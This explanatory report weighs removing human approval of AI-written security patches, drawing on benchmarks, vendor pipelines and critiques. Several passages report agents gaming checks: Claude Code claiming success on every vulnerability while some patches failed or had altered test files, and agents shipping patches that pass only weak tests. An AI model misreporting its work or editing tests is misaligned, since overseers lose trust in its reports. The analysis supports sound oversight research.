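# Removing human sign-off from AI-written security patches: the timeline and the conditions

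## What a person approves when a security patch ships

A security patch changes a program to remove a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker do something they should not be able to do, such as read another user's data or run their own code on someone else's machine. For most of the history of software, people found these flaws and wrote the patches, and other people approved them. An agent, meaning a language model that plans and carries out a task with tools such as a shell and a code editor, can now find and fix some vulnerabilities without a person. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the finalists' fully automated systems found 54 of 70 vulnerabilities planted in real open-source projects and patched 43 (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*).

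Approval has mostly stayed with people. "Human sign-off" means a named person's approval, required before a change enters the source code, goes into a release or is installed on a machine. A patch goes through several such approvals before it reaches a user, and they are easy to confuse. An agent may write a patch without help but still need a maintainer to accept it. A project may accept an agent's patch that nobody has read but still hold it back from release. A hospital may install an update that none of its staff has looked at, even though engineers at the vendor read every line. How far an agent can get through this process alone is also separate from how often its patches are right.

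### From report to installed fix

In this invented example, a small C library reads image files for browsers and photo apps. Each image can carry a text label, which the library copies into a 64-byte space in memory without checking that it fits, an error engineers call a memory-safety bug. A longer label overwrites the memory next to that space, and an attacker who chooses the bytes carefully may get the program to run them as code.

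A person or an agent reports the bug. The project then has to decide whether it is real and how much it matters, which is called triage. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, describes its triage process in *Life of a Security Issue*. An engineer on rotation, the "security shepherd", checks that the bug reproduces, rates its severity, searches for duplicate reports, works out which versions have it and assigns it to a developer.

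The best evidence at this stage that the flaw is real is a proof of vulnerability, which is an input or procedure that triggers it. For the image library, it would be a file with a 200-byte label that crashes any program that opens it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page tells AI assistants to attempt one for every non-trivial bug, on the grounds that many unverified reports sent to maintainers turn out to be invalid.

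Next, the developer (or agent) changes the code and normally adds a regression test, which fails on the old version and passes on the new one, so that the bug can't return unnoticed. Automated systems rebuild the library, feed it the image that caused the crash again, and run the project's existing tests.

**Sign-off at merge.** A maintainer may have to approve a change before it is merged, or added to the official source code. Chromium's *You've just been assigned a security bug…* directs every fix to a "code owner", someone responsible for that part of the code. The maintainer should catch problems the tests do not cover: a patch may treat the wrong cause, leave open a second route to the same flaw, break something users depend on, or do more than its description states.

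Approving a patch can mean certifying different things. In the Linux kernel, a "Signed-off-by" line is chiefly a legal statement. According to the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* guide, the signer certifies that they have the right to pass the code on under an open-source licence. "Reviewed-by" is the technical verdict. The reviewer states that they examined the patch and know of no issue that should keep it out, but expressly does not guarantee that it works. The kernel's rules for AI assistants bar agents from adding Signed-off-by and require the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Human sign-off is therefore partly about accountability, which even an agent that never made a mistake could not provide.

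**Sign-off at release.** After a fix is merged, the vendor, meaning whoever packages and distributes the software, must still decide which versions get it and when. In Chromium, members of the security team, rather than the developer who wrote the fix, decide whether to backport it, which means copying it into versions people already use. A person at this point should catch a patch that is correct in the newest code but wrong in an older branch, or one whose side effects are worse than the minor flaw it fixes. For example, the release manager has to notice if version 2 of the image library stores its labels differently from version 3.

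Vendors often follow this approval with a staged rollout, installing the change on a few machines first and on more only if nothing goes wrong. According to Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle*, a new release generally reaches all users within one to two weeks unless a major issue appears. If something breaks, the vendor can roll back (undo) the change.

But delay gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. An open project's source code is public, so anyone who reads the merged fix can work out the flaw before most users have the update. Chromium keeps the bug report restricted, usually until 14 weeks after the fix, but tells developers they need not hide a change's security purpose. The patch window is the time between a fix becoming public and attackers using the flaw on machines without the fix.

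**Sign-off at installation.** The operator, the organisation that runs the machines, gives the last approval. The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, issued in 2022 by the US standards agency NIST, describes the operator's tasks: ranking the patch against others, scheduling it, confirming that it is authentic, testing it, installing it, verifying that it took effect and continuing to monitor it. The operator should catch a patch that somebody tampered with on the way, or one that clashes with local systems. Installation can also silently change security settings and so open a new hole. According to NIST, installing quickly gives attackers less time but raises the risk of disruption, while testing first lowers that risk but gives attackers more time, uses up staff time and may still miss problems. Operators seldom read source code, so their approval offers little protection against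 a patch that installs cleanly but does not fully fix the flaw. Many users never give this approval, because browsers such as Chrome update themselves.

### Plausible and correct patches

The main difficulty is incomplete fixes, and the image library shows how one comes about. Two functions read labels, one from the file's header and one from its metadata, and both pass the label to a shared helper. In the reported file, the long label is in the header.

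```c
struct image { char label[64]; size_t label_len; };

static void set_label(struct image *img, const char *src, size_t n) {
    memcpy(img->label, src, n);      /* the flaw: n may exceed 64 */
    img->label_len = n;
}

void read_header(struct image *img, const char *src, size_t n) {
    if (n > 64) return;              /* the patch */
    set_label(img, src, n);
}

void read_metadata(struct image *img, const char *src, size_t n) {
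    set_label(img, src, n);          /* same flaw, still reachable */
}
```

With the added line, the reported file no longer causes a crash, and the existing tests, which use short labels, all pass. A patch is called plausible if it stops the known proof of vulnerability and passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. This one is incorrect, because an attacker can still exploit the bug by moving the long label into the metadata.

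A correct patch removes the root cause without breaking intended behaviour or adding a new flaw. Here it would put the check inside `set_label`, where both routes meet. If the library's manual also promises to shorten long labels to 64 bytes, the patch above has a second fault, because it discards them instead. The correct line would then be `if (n > 64) n = 64;` at the top of `set_label`.

Agents do produce patches like this. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which outside input could reach a shell command. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. People make the same mistake. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) cites an incomplete fix in PyYAML, a Python library for reading data files, that later let attackers run code,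 and similar cases in the image library Pillow and the web framework Django. Each led to another entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

How often a plausible patch falls short depends on how strict the checks are and what counts as falling short. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a model from December 2025 on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. They replayed the crashing input, ran the developers' tests, and fuzzed each patched program for twelve hours by running it on automatically altered versions of the crashing input. Codex's patches passed all these checks for 153 vulnerabilities. Security-trained graduate students then reviewed the passing patches, three to a patch, and judged that 34 of them (22%) fixed a symptom but left the underlying defect in place. For the team's own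 tool, the figure was 23 of 152. These are expert judgements rather than working attacks, so some of the 34 may be harmless in practice, but all of them had passed stricter checks than a crash replay and an ordinary test suite.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, instead judged patches for 112 historical bugs using tests that each project's developers had written alongside the real fix. The agent did not see these tests. With Claude Opus 4.7, about 90% of the patches stopped the proof of vulnerability, but roughly a third of those failed the developers' tests. In one of their examples, PHP's `range()` function crashed when a program called it with a number and an empty list. The developers' fix still allows a number with a numeric string, whereas a more defensive patch stops the crash by rejecting both combinations. The defensive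 patch prevents attacks through this bug but will break programs that relied on the old behaviour. The failing third therefore includes both unsafe patches and safe but unwelcome ones, and it is not comparable with the 22%.

### What it means for an agent to review its own patches

The phrase covers arrangements that deserve very different amounts of trust. In the weakest, the model that wrote the patch rereads it and reports whether the job is done. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 19 Java vulnerabilities from the DARPA contest, and it reported success on every one. The researchers then ran the full test suites themselves and confirmed 16. In the other three, the patched program failed its functional tests or the agent had modified the test files. One failure was an endless loop in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates servers. The agent had stopped before testing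 its patch against every proof of vulnerability.

A project can instead give the patch to a second model, or to a second copy of the same model with different instructions. How independent this review is depends on how much the judge differs from the author. Bai and colleagues examined 170 patches that passed functional checks but were insecure. In 87 of the 115 that came from multi-agent systems, a reviewing agent took part but did not stop the flaw. In one case, the planning agent forgot to confine a file path to a safe folder, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent checked that the feature was complete and approved it. The evidence is limited because every role ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers also counted only the flaws that got through, so their data can't be used to tell how many the reviewing agents caught.

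In the remaining arrangement, no model judges the patch, which ships only if tests pass or a mathematical proof succeeds. Tests try some inputs, while a proof covers all of them, but only for the property that somebody wrote down. Requiring a proof that the image library never writes past 64 bytes would have exposed the flawed patch at once, but it would also have let through a patch that deleted labels altogether. The agent must also be unable to alter the tests, as the episode with Claude Code shows.

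The false-accept rate, the share of wrong patches that a reviewer lets through, applies to all of these and to human reviewers.

### Removing approval and relocating it

An organisation that stops approving each patch could still read a sample of them. Suppose a project merges 1,000 agent-written patches a month, 20 of them wrong, and a person reads one in twenty. On average, that person will see one wrong patch, and the other 19 will go through unread. The project can use the sample to estimate how good its agents are, but sampling does very little to stop any particular mistake.

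With alerts, a person reads a patch only when something triggers a review, such as a change to login code or a disagreement between two models, so the protection depends on how well the triggers are chosen. Review after deployment relies on rollback and works best for patches that visibly break something. The flawed patch in the image library would break nothing, so crash reports would show nothing unusual until somebody attacked through the metadata, and a rollback at that point would only restore the original hole. Real systems combine these methods. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes people who review consequential changes, handle exceptions and check deployed fixes while agents do the routine work.

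Opinion on human approval falls into three camps. Some hold that a named person should keep approving every security patch before it ships. Others would remove human approval in stages, starting where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, and going further as the track record justifies it. Still others expect attackers to become so fast that organisations will have to give up human approval whether or not the evidence supports it.

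## The case for keeping a human reviewer

Supporters of human sign-off argue that a wrong security patch does unusual harm, and that automated checks cannot yet tell wrong patches from right ones reliably enough for patches to ship without a human reading them. This argument doesn't require reviewers to catch every mistake.

### Intent that nobody wrote down

Fixing a vulnerability requires knowing what the program's owners meant it to allow, which they often never recorded. Suppose an online shop has a bug that lets any logged-in user open any customer's order. An agent fixes it by letting each user see only their own orders. The exploit now fails and the tests pass, but the patch also locks out support staff, who need to open customers' orders and whose access no test covered. A maintainer who knows the business would probably notice this, but the agent has only the code and the bug report.

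In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, the security consultancy SRLabs sees the most danger in code that controls logins, permissions, quotas and payments, where a change can look correct and still enforce the wrong rule. AI-written code often comes without an explanation of intent that a person vouches for, so reviewers have to work out what a change is for before they can judge whether it is safe. For such changes, SRLabs asks for written rules, at least one test of something the program must refuse, and a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output.

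The gap extends beyond permissions. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that both the over-strict `range()` patch described earlier and the correct one passed PHP's existing tests. Only the test that PHP's maintainers wrote for the real fix distinguished the two.

The argument is weaker when owners write down their intent, because an automated check can then use it. The argument also assumes that the reviewer knows the intent, which is likely for someone who has maintained a project for ten years but much less likely for a volunteer who took it over recently.

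### Fixes that only look finished

While operators know a vulnerability is open, they can switch off the affected feature, restrict access to it or watch for attacks. Once they install a patch, they have little reason to continue. A patch that stops the crash but leaves the flaw is therefore worse than no patch wherever operators would otherwise have kept other defences in place. Le and colleagues call such a patch "strictly worse than no fix at all", but that is too strong as a general rule, because even a narrow patch stops attackers who merely copy the published exploit.

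In a recent case, researchers at the security company TrendAI reported a vulnerability in LiteLLM, software that companies use to connect their systems to different AI models. When they examined the update, they bypassed the fix in less than a second, according to etn.se's *AI:s säkerhetspatch knäcktes på en sekund*. The version history showed that the developers had used AI to write the patch. Attackers were already trying to exploit the flaw on TrendAI's decoy machines to steal cloud credentials. Of the 4,459 LiteLLM installations that TrendAI found online, 65% ran a version older than the patch, and the operators who had updated were not fully protected either. TrendAI advises treating AI-written patches as suggestions. The case is good evidence that such patches can create false confidence, but we can learn little from it about the value of human review, because a maintainer may well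 have approved the patch.

A wrong fix in public code also helps attackers by showing them where the flaw was and what the developer thought it was. In March 2026 the developers of Roundcube, an open-source webmail program, fixed a flaw that let attackers make the mail server fetch pages from inside a private network. They blocked links to private addresses, but Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026) reports that the check missed other ways of writing the same addresses, as well as domain names that lead to them. Closing the gaps took three more entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, the last in August.

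Oren Yomtov of Terra Security searched that catalogue and GitHub's reviewed advisories for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete. The share of open-source fixes reported broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3% after March 2026, according to ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’*. Fixes for flaws that attackers were already exploiting were broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors. Yomtov attributes this to the number of people studying them. Terra does not blame AI-written patches for the rise. More people and agents now look for ways around fixes, which would increase the number of reports even if the fixes were no worse than before. The data support the claim that attackers and researchers study patches closely, but they don't show that a human reviewer would have stopped the bad ones.

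### The Off-by-1 Labs study

Companies defending human review have lately cited *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study from Off-by-1 Labs, a research unit that the password-manager company 1Password launched in August 2026. In it, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet measured how well two leading models patched new and difficult vulnerabilities. FLAWED stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects" and is also the name of their test harness, which runs the patching attempts and grades the results.

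The team picked six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026 so that the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. One was "Copy Fail", which lets an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. Another was a memory error in Chrome. The other four let attackers run their own code through the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI, or Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. The team also picked only vulnerabilities whose real fixes changed several files, functions or code paths.

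Researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at their default reasoning effort ("medium" and "high" respectively), under the arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to approved security users. For each vulnerability, they used nine prompts that differed in detail, style and accuracy, and three ways of working: a single attempt, repeated attempts with an automatic validator, and free exploration. With 20 attempts at every combination, each model produced 540 patches per vulnerability, for a total of 6,480 patches. The researchers then searched each agent's transcript for signs that it had looked for the real fix, removed 400 patches on those grounds and analysed the remaining 6,080. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the August results in full.

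| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the vulnerability, behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Closed the vulnerability but changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one exploit path open | 49.3% |
| Closed the vulnerability but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the vulnerability open and added a new one | 2.2% |

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the changes in behaviour were often small. Some patches altered how the program read expressions, some rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones, and some replaced a list of permitted inputs with a list of forbidden ones. When a patch left an attack path open, the agent had often closed the path shown in the proof of vulnerability but missed a parallel one, as in the image-library example.

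The 1Password team judged that 37.5% of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile, meaning they blocked the way to the dangerous code but left it in place. The Spring AI flaw arose because user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the input, which stops the known attack but may not stop one written differently. A sound fix would replace the component with a restricted evaluator. 1Password's research page, *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, puts robust fixes at 17% of all patches. In comments quoted by Underhill (2026) in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Keith Hoodlet, who co-wrote the research, described the 17% as a share of the clean fixes. The first reading fits the other numbers better, since reducing 26% by 37.5% leaves about 16%.

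A prompt could include advice on the cause of the flaw or how to fix it. Underhill reports that what the lab called the fix-success rate was 65.0% with correct advice, 50.4% with no advice and 15.2% with wrong advice. Agents often followed wrong advice even after their own tools had produced evidence against it. In an unattended system, the advice may come from another model or an automated scanner, and no one is there to question it.

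However, 1Password's revised account puts the share of clean fixes at 31% with carefully checked guidance and 15% with incorrect information. The August figure of 65% overstates the share of good patches, probably because it includes patches that closed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour. Oddly, the figure for incorrect guidance barely changed between the two versions, while the figure for checked guidance halved. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but both versions show a large drop when the guidance is wrong.

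GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both graded each patch against the real fix, and the model that wrote the patch did so in a fresh session with a separate prompt. The lab averaged the two grades, because the models differed in how they marked their own work, and flagged disagreements for people to look at. An attempt, including automated validation, cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, but neither figure includes the work of confirming that the patch is complete and breaks nothing.

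From these results the team concluded that an AI-written patch that no person reviews is "a net-negative by a considerable margin". They measured what the patches did to the code but not how much harm each outcome causes, so the conclusion depends on the value assigned to each row of the table. For example, if a patch gains 1 point for closing a flaw, loses half a point for breaking behaviour and loses 1 for adding a flaw, and an incomplete patch scores 0, the average patch scores about a third of a point, a net benefit. The average turns negative only if each incomplete patch does harm worth about two thirds of a point. The conclusion therefore rests on the argument that incomplete patches do harm by creating false confidence, and it is most convincing for software whose owners would otherwise have kept other protections running.

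### Replies to the study

The harshest reply, security writer Davi Ottenheimer's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026), drew its main evidence from the paper itself. The automated grades agreed with the team's manual review only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, the reference fix contained an off-by-one error, a limit wrong by one, which the kernel's maintainers corrected in their next change. Of the 783 Copy Fail patches, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught 24 of those 248. In the Chrome case, some 40% of the patches with the right overall design had moved the flaw to another part of the code, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

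The researchers disclosed the problems themselves, which is hard to reconcile with Ottenheimer's claim that the published figures are disinformation. The errors he documents make the patches look better than they were, so correcting them would lower the 26%, although the graders may have been too strict on the other four vulnerabilities. The Copy Fail result may be more useful than the headline figure for deciding whether to remove human sign-off. Two strong models checked 248 patches with a known bug and missed it in nine out of ten, although the answer key was faulty.

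His objection that the study has no human baseline is harder to answer. The kernel's maintainers shipped the same off-by-one error, so people also get these fixes wrong. The team tested models as authors of patches but didn't test whether a maintainer with twenty minutes to spare would have rejected the bad ones. The results show that difficult patches need a strong check, but not that ordinary human review is strong enough.

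The results are also limited by the choice of vulnerabilities. Thousands of patches for six bugs measure performance on those six precisely, but they are a poor guide to the next bug, especially as the rate of clean fixes varied widely between the six. The team also deliberately chose hard cases, and other tests give much higher figures. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by the automated-patching group Team Atlanta, reports that the best coding agents of early 2026 correctly patched about 45 of 63 vulnerabilities (71%), up from 33 for a 2025 agent on the same set, though each configuration was run only once. In the tests by Le and colleagues, Opus 4.7 satisfied the maintainers' own tests on about 61% of bugs. Opus 4.7 is older than the model 1Password used, so the gap between 61% and 26% must come mostly from the bugs, the prompts and the grading. A project whose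 vulnerabilities are mostly simple should expect better than 26%, but even at 71%, more than a quarter of the patches would be missing or wrong.

The agents might also have done better with more opportunity to run and attack the patched program. FLAWED can supply a script that checks whether the flaw is still there, but the study kept default tool settings and cost limits, and one of its three workflows allowed only a single attempt. 1Password now accepts that these constraints may have limited the agents, and names stronger verification as the next thing to test. The tested models are also no longer the newest. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* pointed out that the team had not tested Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which their makers present as much stronger at security work. The lab has released its tools and all 6,480 patches, so anyone with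 access to a newer model can repeat the experiment.

1Password sells security products and used the paper to launch a research brand, which is a reason for caution. Suha Sabi Hussain, a security researcher, also criticises the paper's scholarship in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026). She says it cites only 19 sources, overlooks relevant work such as Meta's AutoPatchBench, and uses "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry. The critics have interests too. The security firm Trail of Bits called the benchmark misleading in a September rebuttal, but it is OpenAI's partner in a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source projects. Trail of Bits engineers opened 64 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in the programme's first week, according to the firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The 1Password paper used two patches from the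 programme as a case study. Trail of Bits is also the most recent former employer of the 1Password paper's authors, and Hussain once worked there.

1Password has since revised its account, and the paper has updates dated 26 October that Hoodlet did not write. The company's first headline for the work was about the need for expert human review, but the current title is about the quality of the information given to models. The company has also changed its description of the original hypothesis. In the August paper, the team expected patches to fail or add flaws more than 30% of the time, but according to the revised account, they expected more than 67% to succeed. The clean-fix rate was 26%, so the first prediction was right and the second was wrong.

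### What would change supporters' minds

Most companies that defend human review present it as a judgement about current tools. Xint, which sells AI-based vulnerability discovery, deliberately omitted a button that would open a pull request automatically. Leano (2026) explains in *Xint's Auto-Remediation Approach* that engineers have to copy each fix into the code by hand, so they at least see it. He says this often takes a person less than 30 minutes per bug. In the company's own initial tests, about 80% of its patches worked without adding problems, but it still wants a person to approve them.

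Leano's reasoning is partly practical. An outside service often can't build a customer's software, and many projects have tests that already fail, sometimes at random, so an agent can't easily tell whether its patch broke anything. A customer that gave the agent a working build and reliable tests would remove that objection. Leano describes the missing button as a choice "at least for now".

Tim Jarrett, vice president of product at the code-security company Veracode, told CyberScoop that it is premature to let agents merge patches freely. He thinks automation can handle some flaws, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field, but that others can be exploited in several ways and need more context. He also expects agents to produce more code than people can read. He proposes an automated reviewer, preferably a different tool from the one that wrote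 the patch, and a person who nine times out of ten might only confirm that the cross-check passed. In those cases, a named person would approve the patch without anyone having read it.

SRLabs thinks the shortage of expert reviewers could ease if automated patching becomes reliable for narrow classes of flaws. Anthropic, whose model was one of the two in the study, told 1Password that domain experts should remain the final reviewers "at current model capabilities". Anthropic wants verification to rely on running the patched program rather than reading the code. Both positions could change if patches pass that kind of testing.

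Better test results would not satisfy the Linux kernel's rule on human responsibility. The maintainers would have to decide that someone else, perhaps the company that runs the agent, can take responsibility for a patch that no person has read.

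## The case for handing over approval in stages

Supporters of a staged handover mostly accept that agents write too many bad patches to ship them all without review. They would therefore limit where agents can act alone, rather than require human approval for every patch indefinitely. An organisation would measure how often the agents make mistakes and give them more autonomy only when the results justify it. For example, it might first let agents merge fixes to an internal reporting tool while a person still approves every change to the login system.

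OpenAI similarly advises other organisations to start with read-only scans and alert reviews, then add live triage and a few automated actions, while people continue to oversee high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. An agent with permission to act can do more harm by mistake than a scanner can, because it can take down a service rather than just waste somebody's time.

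### Permission to write and permission to ship

Code-hosting platforms already let an organisation separate permission to write a patch from permission to merge it. The organisation can let an agent copy the code into a separate branch, change it there and open a pull request, but block any merge until a named person approves. It can also keep the credentials for installing software on live machines in another system that the agent can't reach. Agents can then draft a fix for every flaw in the backlog without touching anything a customer uses.

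Permission to write patches and permission to ship them require different evidence. Suppose an agent gets seven patches in ten right, roughly the best result in Team Atlanta's tests. It is probably useful for drafting, because the reviewer throws away three patches but doesn't have to write the other seven. If the agent could ship its own work, the three bad patches would reach users unless an automated check stopped them. The decision to let it ship therefore depends on how many wrong patches remain after all the other checks have run, rather than on how well it writes patches. OpenAI made this distinction in its own security work, expanding how much work agents could do separately from what they were allowed to change.

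Organisations can also hand over the decision that a flaw is fixed, where automation has gone further. By June 2026, Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding and patching flaws, had automatically marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed, while human reviewers had marked about 70,000, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). People still chose which changes to apply. But an automatic "fixed" label on an incomplete patch would create the false confidence that supporters of human review worry about, even if a person had approved the merge.

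### OpenAI's Defense Factory

The most detailed account of a staged handover describes the Defense Factory, OpenAI's system for continuously finding and fixing flaws, which it made public in September 2026. The system grew out of an emergency security sprint that involved more than 250 people and covered more than 100 service areas. On the first day, they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

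1. Agents build an inventory. They compare cloud records, deployment settings and ownership data to work out which systems exist, what code runs on the exposed ones and who is responsible for them.
2. Agents search for flaws, using the inventory and a description of likely attacks, and add their findings to reports from existing tools.
3. Agents run the application in an isolated environment and try to trigger each suspected flaw, which OpenAI calls dynamic validation. A flaw that an agent has only traced through the source code doesn't count as validated. Agents also look for duplicates, which made up 37% of findings.
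4. Agents assign each confirmed flaw to a team, and people settle unclear cases. Teams accepted 90.6% of the assignments.
5. Codex writes a patch and tests it against running services, to see whether it closes the flaw and whether normal behaviour survives. After human review and an authorised deployment, a further check tests the fix on the live system.

The check after deployment matters because OpenAI found that some merged patches had not reached all the machines that needed them.

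Agents reproduced 19.5% of the findings by running the software, and OpenAI reports a false-positive rate of 0.81% after this validation. This rate supports letting agents confirm flaws and open tickets without a person checking each one, but it doesn't measure the quality of their patches.

A November 2026 survey by authors from NIST and universities describes the Defense Factory as a pipeline for OpenAI's partners, but according to OpenAI, the sprint, the figures and the patched services were all internal. This description may come from confusion with the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, announced in June, through which security companies can build OpenAI's models into products for their customers. OpenAI does encourage others to copy the Defense Factory, and its *Defense Factory playbook* offers a six-week plan for doing so.

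### What the rollback rate leaves out

OpenAI rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes. Human reviewers had checked the fixes before any could be rolled back, so this rate measures the combined performance of the agents and reviewers. It doesn't show that more than 99% of Codex's patches were right or that the reviewers added little.

When people review patches, the rollback rate can be much lower than the agents' error rate. In an invented example, agents write 1,000 patches, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 80 of those and reject none of the good ones, so 920 patches ship, 20 of them wrong. Five of the 20 break something that users notice, and engineers roll them back. The rollback rate is 5 in 920, or about 0.5%, although 10% of the agents' patches were wrong. Without reviewers, all 100 wrong patches would ship. If the same proportion broke something noticeable, engineers would roll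 back 25 and leave 75 in place, compared with 15 with review.

The example also shows why a rollback is different from an error. Engineers roll back a patch only when they notice a problem, so an incomplete fix like the one in the image library would have counted as a success. A team may also roll back a correct patch because it clashed with another change, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than the rollback rate.

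OpenAI doesn't say how many fixes its 0.53% rollback rate covers. The rate could come from one rollback among 189 fixes or 53 among 10,000. If there was only one rollback, the long-run rate could easily be several times higher. OpenAI also chose which figures to publish, and it sells the models and tools that produced them.

It is also unclear whether people reviewed every patch. In the description of the loop, human review comes before deployment, but a summary of the same process says people review "consequential changes", which could mean that agents merged some minor fixes without approval. OpenAI has not published the share of agent-written patches that reviewers rejected or rewrote, which would be a more useful figure because it estimates what would have shipped without review.

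### Who approves the patches elsewhere

The people who approve patches from CodeMender, Google DeepMind's security agent, have changed as the tool has spread. Popa and Flynn (2025) reported in *Introducing CodeMender* that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes after six months of development. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, and the projects' maintainers then decided whether to accept it.

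In July 2026 Google released a preview of CodeMender for customers to use on their own code. The agent builds a working exploit to confirm a flaw, writes a patch and has another model judge whether the patch breaks anything else. Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026) reports that no change enters a repository without manual approval. In this version the approval comes from the customer's own developers, who, according to Google Cloud, review each patch before they commit it.

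The same month, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that looks for bugs in open-source projects by running them on automatically generated inputs. The service now attaches patches to reports of memory-safety bugs in C and C++ programs (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). This is a sensible place to start, because such bugs often cause a crash that an agent can reproduce. Google sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code. Google's engineers read each patch before a maintainer sees it, but the company calls this "a temporary measure during this beta phase".

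When Google's engineers stop reviewing the patches, the maintainer will be the only human reviewer. Google's automated checks establish that a patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests, which makes it plausible but doesn't show that it is correct. CodeMender also tries to identify the root cause, but a maintainer would have to trust its diagnosis or investigate. Google presents the service as a way to reduce maintainers' work, but removing its own engineers would leave maintainers with more to check in each patch.

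*Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026) describes agents that scan every code change to Google's infrastructure and stop hundreds of vulnerabilities a month before they reach the codebase or live systems. Agents can do this scanning without the authority to ship patches. A mistaken objection delays an engineer, but it cannot put a bad patch into service.

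Google's Project Fortify also uses AI to help with patching. *AI-Assisted Patching Lessons From Google's Project Fortify*, from the data-science organisation ODSC, recommends taking a test that exposes the flaw and running it on the deployed version, then on the patched one, so that a reviewer has something concrete to challenge. It adds that the test won't reveal whether the patch also blocks legitimate requests. ODSC is an outside commentator, and its advice on reviewing such patches doesn't establish who approves them at Google.

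Eli Block, an engineer at Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, wrote that the company had fixed about 100 security issues in six days "with 0 humans". Ramp is sometimes taken as proof that a company can do without people. According to *Ramp's Security Agents, How Datadog Caught Malicious OSS Contributions, Obliterating Model Refusals*, from the newsletter tl;dr sec, separate agents searched for different types of flaw. Another agent tried to disprove their reports, and this cut false positives by about 40% in a sample. A validating agent then wrote a test that would pass only if the code was secure, and a fixing agent changed the code until it passed.

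The "0 humans" refers to finding the flaws and writing the fixes. OpenAI, which uses Ramp as an example in its playbook, says people reviewed the pull requests. This account is second-hand, but OpenAI had little reason to invent human reviewers in a story about automation.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, gives its agents less freedom than Ramp's headline suggests. It built a harness, software that directs agents through a series of tasks, and ran it on 128 code repositories. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a "Fixer" agent that adapts a proposed patch to the project's style and runs the relevant test, which must fail before the patch and pass afterwards. If the test still fails after the patch, the system blocks the change and alerts a person.

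Even when the test passes, the Fixer is not allowed to merge the patch, and a person must review it. Cloudflare calls this requirement "non-negotiable". It warns that a model left to patch freely will fix a security bug but break an unrelated feature or add new bugs. Its compliance rules also require a reliable record of who approved each change. Fewer errors would address the warning, but Cloudflare would still need that record.

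The Linux kernel's rules on AI-written code apply to patches from any company. A human submitter and a maintainer must therefore both approve each fix from OpenAI's November 2026 work on 948 kernel flaws before it enters the official kernel. OpenAI says it also pays security researchers, through its Patch the Planet programme, to validate patches before maintainers see them.

### An agent with the right to approve

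TRM Labs, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions for investigators and financial companies, has gone further by letting an agent approve some changes. Jessurun and Franklin (2026), in *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2*, describe an agent that reads proposed changes to the company's infrastructure and decides whether to approve, flag or abstain. It may approve only a short list of changes:

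- new read-only permissions on systems that customers don't use
- a single addition to the list of permitted outbound connections
- the activation of additional cloud services
- changes to formatting alone.

The agent sends everything else to a person, including deletions and anything that touches live systems. TRM lists the agent's account as a code owner in the repository's settings, so the agent's approval satisfies a rule that would otherwise require a person's approval. A project that works this way can extend the agent's authority by adding its account to another line in the settings file.

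However, these approvals cover infrastructure changes, and the agent doesn't approve security patches it wrote itself. When it fixes a vulnerable dependency (outside code that TRM's software relies on), it opens a pull request and waits. As of June 2026, a person still merged every code change. TRM planned to start automatically merging changes that fit the narrowest recurring patterns in the second half of the year, if the automated tests passed.

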